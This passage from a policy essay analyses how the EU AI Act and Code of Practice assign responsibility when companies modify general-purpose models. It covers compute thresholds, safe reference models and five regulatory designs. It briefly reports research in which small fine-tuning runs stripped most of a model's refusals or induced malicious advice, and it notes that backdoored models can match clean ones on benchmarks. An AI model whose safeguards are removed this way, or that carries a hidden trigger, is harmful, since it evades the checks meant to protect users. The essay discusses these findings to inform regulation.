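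The delivery assistant isn't high-risk, so it has no conformity assessment to depart from. The retailer can change the assistant's model, tools or both without triggering Article 25, as long as any new purpose isn't on the high-risk list.

### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, they use training compute:

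compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, would take 3 × 10^25 operations to train at the usual six operations per parameter per token, so the threshold would be 10^25. The table compares this with three small fine-tuning runs on the same model. The numbers of examples in the last two runs come from experiments by Betley's and Qi's teams, but the example lengths and the numbers of passes over the data are assumptions.

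| Fine-tuning data | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 parcel chats of 1,000 tokens, three passes | 15 million | 9 × 10^18 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 6,000 insecure programming answers of 500 tokens, one pass | 3 million | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Ten harmful examples of 500 tokens, five passes | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1 in 670 million |

The retailer would have to train the model on nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Yet fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The amount of compute used in training is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

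If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Training on the parcel chats would still use about 370,000 times less compute than the first limit.

The rule has practical advantages. A company can check it with simple arithmetic, and a shop that fine-tunes a model on its own chats doesn't have to document a model it barely understands. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion forward-looking. It also argues that the original developer can't foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. That is a good reason to include large modifications but not to leave out small ones.

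The Commission's case for a relative threshold is also incomplete. The Commission points out that the same modification takes more compute on a model with more parameters, so a fixed limit would treat large models more strictly. But the compute used to train the original model also depends on the amount of training text. If the developer had trained our invented model on twice as much text, the threshold would double, although fine-tuning it on parcel chats would take the same amount of compute.

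A small modification might still make a company a provider, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. Endal and colleagues stress that the general test, a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, takes precedence. Removing a frontier model's refusals arguably meets that test, however little compute it takes. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only the threshold and says modifiers become providers in "exceptional circumstances". A company that relied on the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it was exempt.

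Another option is to classify modifications by type. Endal and colleagues report that Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg treat fine-tuning and distillation as substantial changes, but exclude most changes to prompts or added reference material. This approach would cover fine-tuning on insecure code but, applied mechanically, would also cover a shop that fine-tunes its assistant only to sound friendlier.

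When a modification falls below the threshold, responsibility appears to stay with the original developer, even though it didn't make the change. The law firm Orrick infers this from the guidelines in its briefing *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), with an exception when the customer markets the modified model under its own name. In any case, the Code gives developers who sign it some responsibility for such changes, because their safeguards must be sufficiently robust against attacks that use fine-tuning. A developer can monitor its own fine-tuning service, but not people who have downloaded the weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may help decide who has modified the model.

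Above the threshold, the modifier's ordinary duties cover only its own changes and data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55.

The rule may have changed since 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission published the original. The date could be a mistake or refer to a revision, so a company near the threshold should check for a newer version.

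### Models that count as safe by comparison

Under the Code, a developer can also rely on another model's safety assessment. It doesn't have to repeat all the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Both terms apply to one systemic risk at a time, so a model might qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for the risk of cyberattacks.

A safe reference model must meet three conditions. First, either a full risk assessment found its risk acceptable and the developer has reported this to the AI Office, or the model was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025. Second, the developer must know enough about the model. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, but for another company's model the developer needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the weights. Third, there must be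 no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

The word "safe" is therefore too strong for some older models, because a model that was on the market by the cutoff date can qualify without having had the full assessment.

The new model has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
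- No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Versions of the text differ on what to compare. A copy of the official PDF lists architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards in the last condition. The web version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* omits architecture and affordances. Affordances include access to tools, so the difference could matter for a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but comes with a browser. The final clause on other reasonable grounds should still cover that case.

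A model that qualifies doesn't need independent evaluation for the risk in question, and its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also lists an exemption from publishing a summary. In return, the developer must justify the comparison to the AI Office and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped work.

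*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra work to do on them.

### Whether safety is easier to inherit than risk

How reliably a model inherits safety from a reference model depends on why the reference model was safe. If Opus can't help with a biological weapon, a smaller and weaker model from the same training process probably can't either. Safety that comes from missing knowledge carries over reliably, as long as nobody adds that knowledge through training or a search tool.

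If Opus has the ability but reliably refuses, the smaller model may have learned most of the ability but less of the restraint. In Lei and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 refused nearly all plain off-topic questions, while the older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku refused hardly any. This shows that a model's family name is a poor guide to how strictly it keeps to its limits, though it doesn't test the Code's comparison, because the questions were harmless and the models came from different generations.

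Dispositions and backdoors are even harder to assess. A well-behaved model and one with a hidden trigger can get the same score on a capability benchmark, as happened in the poisoning experiments. The Code's last condition covers only "known" differences and reasonable suspicions, so a change that nobody has noticed doesn't count against the new model.

A derived model generally inherits risk more easily than safety, because it becomes dangerous if it keeps even one harmful ability and loses the safeguard against it. The exception is when the original model was safe because it lacked the harmful ability. The Code would be more convincing if it readily granted the exemptions in that case and required new tests of the safeguards in all others.

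The retailer can't use the comparison, because the Code is for providers of models with systemic risk and the Act has no equivalent rule that treats a product as low-risk because its model passed an assessment. This seems right, since the developer's assessment doesn't cover the retailer's refund tool or its access to the mailbox.

### Five ways to write the rules

Legislators could deal with inherited risk in at least five ways. The table shows roughly how each would affect three versions of the retailer's product, assuming the model inside carries systemic risk.

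| Design | Message router | Delivery assistant | Assistant with browser and staff mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on use alone | No check of the model | No check of the model | No check of the model |
| High-risk unless the provider shows limits | Passes on its 12 permitted outputs | Has to show how well its limits work | Probably high-risk |
| Parallel duties on model and system | Developer assesses the model | The same | The same |
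| Capability or safeguard tests for systems | Passes easily | Tests for specified harmful outputs | Tests of what it can reach and do |
| Direct rules for downstream developers | Probably exempt | Depends on the modification | Covered if the added tools raise the risk enough |

#### Rules based on use alone

Supporters of this design can argue that a general model is a poor target for regulation, because the same skill serves harmless and harmful uses. An employment regulator also knows what a fair hiring process looks like, while nobody can list everything a general model might do. The retailer would have clear rules that are cheap to follow.

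The main objection is that nobody would have to examine the abilities all these products share. A thousand shops could each run a product with an unobjectionable purpose and the same backdoor, and none of them would have the access needed to look for it. The risk from weapons knowledge also depends less on a product's use, because such knowledge is dangerous in almost any product that reveals it.

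#### A presumption of high risk

Under this design, a system built on a general model would be high-risk unless its provider showed that it had effectively confined the model. This rule would close the gap in paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, where a consistent description appears to be enough. It would also reward companies for building routers and using fixed templates, which are limits an inspector can check.

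But the presumption would cover a great many harmless products. No shop can prove that an assistant writing free text is harmless, so the outcome would depend on how much evidence the regulator required. Shops that fell short of that standard would have to meet requirements designed for systems that judge people.

#### Parallel duties

The present Act works roughly this way. Its best feature is that it assigns each examination to the company that can carry it out. The developer examines the model, and the provider of a high-risk system examines the finished product.

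One objection is that the model rules aren't really based on risk, since the amount of computation used in training determines whether a model enters the strict class. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, but that estimates suggested hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, consider capabilities or make the classification easier to contest.

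The objection is a fair criticism of the threshold, but less so of the duties that follow, which require developers to estimate the probability and severity of actual harms. A crude threshold for choosing which developers to examine is tolerable if the examination itself is good. I think a more serious weakness is the gap between the two sets of duties. The developer has to consider foreseeable uses, but no one has to assess the particular combination of model, tools and permissions in a product outside the high-risk class.

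Enforcement is also at an early stage. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to intensify them after August 2026.

#### Capability or safeguard tests for systems

The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images already works this way. A similar test for agents could start with the accounts, files and amount of money the system can access. The retailer can list these without knowing anything about the model's weights, and the list changes when the retailer adds a browser to the system, even though the system's purpose stays the same.

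Deciding what to test for is difficult because some harmful outputs are hard to recognise and others are too rare for any affordable test to find. Small companies would also struggle to pay for testing if every chatbot needed expert attackers. Testing only for a few severe outputs and for what the system can do would avoid much of this, but it would leave ordinary faults, such as a chatbot inventing a returns policy, to other rules.

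#### Direct rules for downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines companies that modify another developer's model through fine-tuning, added software or other techniques. These companies can undo the original developer's safeguards or add capabilities, sometimes by accident, which weakens any law that regulates only the original developer. Lawmakers could regulate these companies directly, for example by requiring them to test the modified model for new dangerous capabilities or to report incidents.

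Williams and colleagues take seriously the objection to placing duties on companies that modify these models. The companies are numerous, varied and spread around the world. Many lack the access they need to identify the risks they create, and the burden would fall hardest on small ones. The original developer can't manage those risks alone either, because it can't predict every modification, and strict duties might lead it to forbid useful modifications.

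They also consider relying on existing liability law and voluntary guidance, which would keep regulation narrow but might not reduce the risk enough. They recommend issuing guidance now and making original developers responsible for some of the risk from later modifications. Legislators would then add targeted duties for downstream companies only where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for fine-tuning services, which the developer controls, but is less useful for downloadable models, because the developer's influence largely ends at release.

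A case in Endal and colleagues' guide shows why somebody has to settle these roles. Unique AI, a Swiss company, builds agents for banks and insurers on models from OpenAI and others. Based on a law firm's opinion, it considers itself a distributor, not a provider, in most deployments, because it adds instructions, data and software without changing the model. That may be correct for its contracts. But these additions determine much of what an agent can do, so a law that treats them as minor does not address a large part of the risk.

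### A contrast from Britain

Britain has considered regulating AI models both by their purpose and by their capability. Williams and colleagues describe a proposed offence in the Crime and Policing Bill covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. In 2025 they expected a separate bill to impose duties on developers of the most powerful models. The government's AI update of September 2026 lists no such bill.

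The proposed offence is easy to justify, because a model optimised for this material has no legitimate use to weigh against the harm. But as Williams and colleagues describe it, the offence would probably not cover a general image model that can produce the same material without being optimised for it. A law based only on capability might cover the general model if it were among the most powerful, but miss a small model trained for this crime. The EU's new ban covers systems built on either kind of model, because it considers both purpose and capability.
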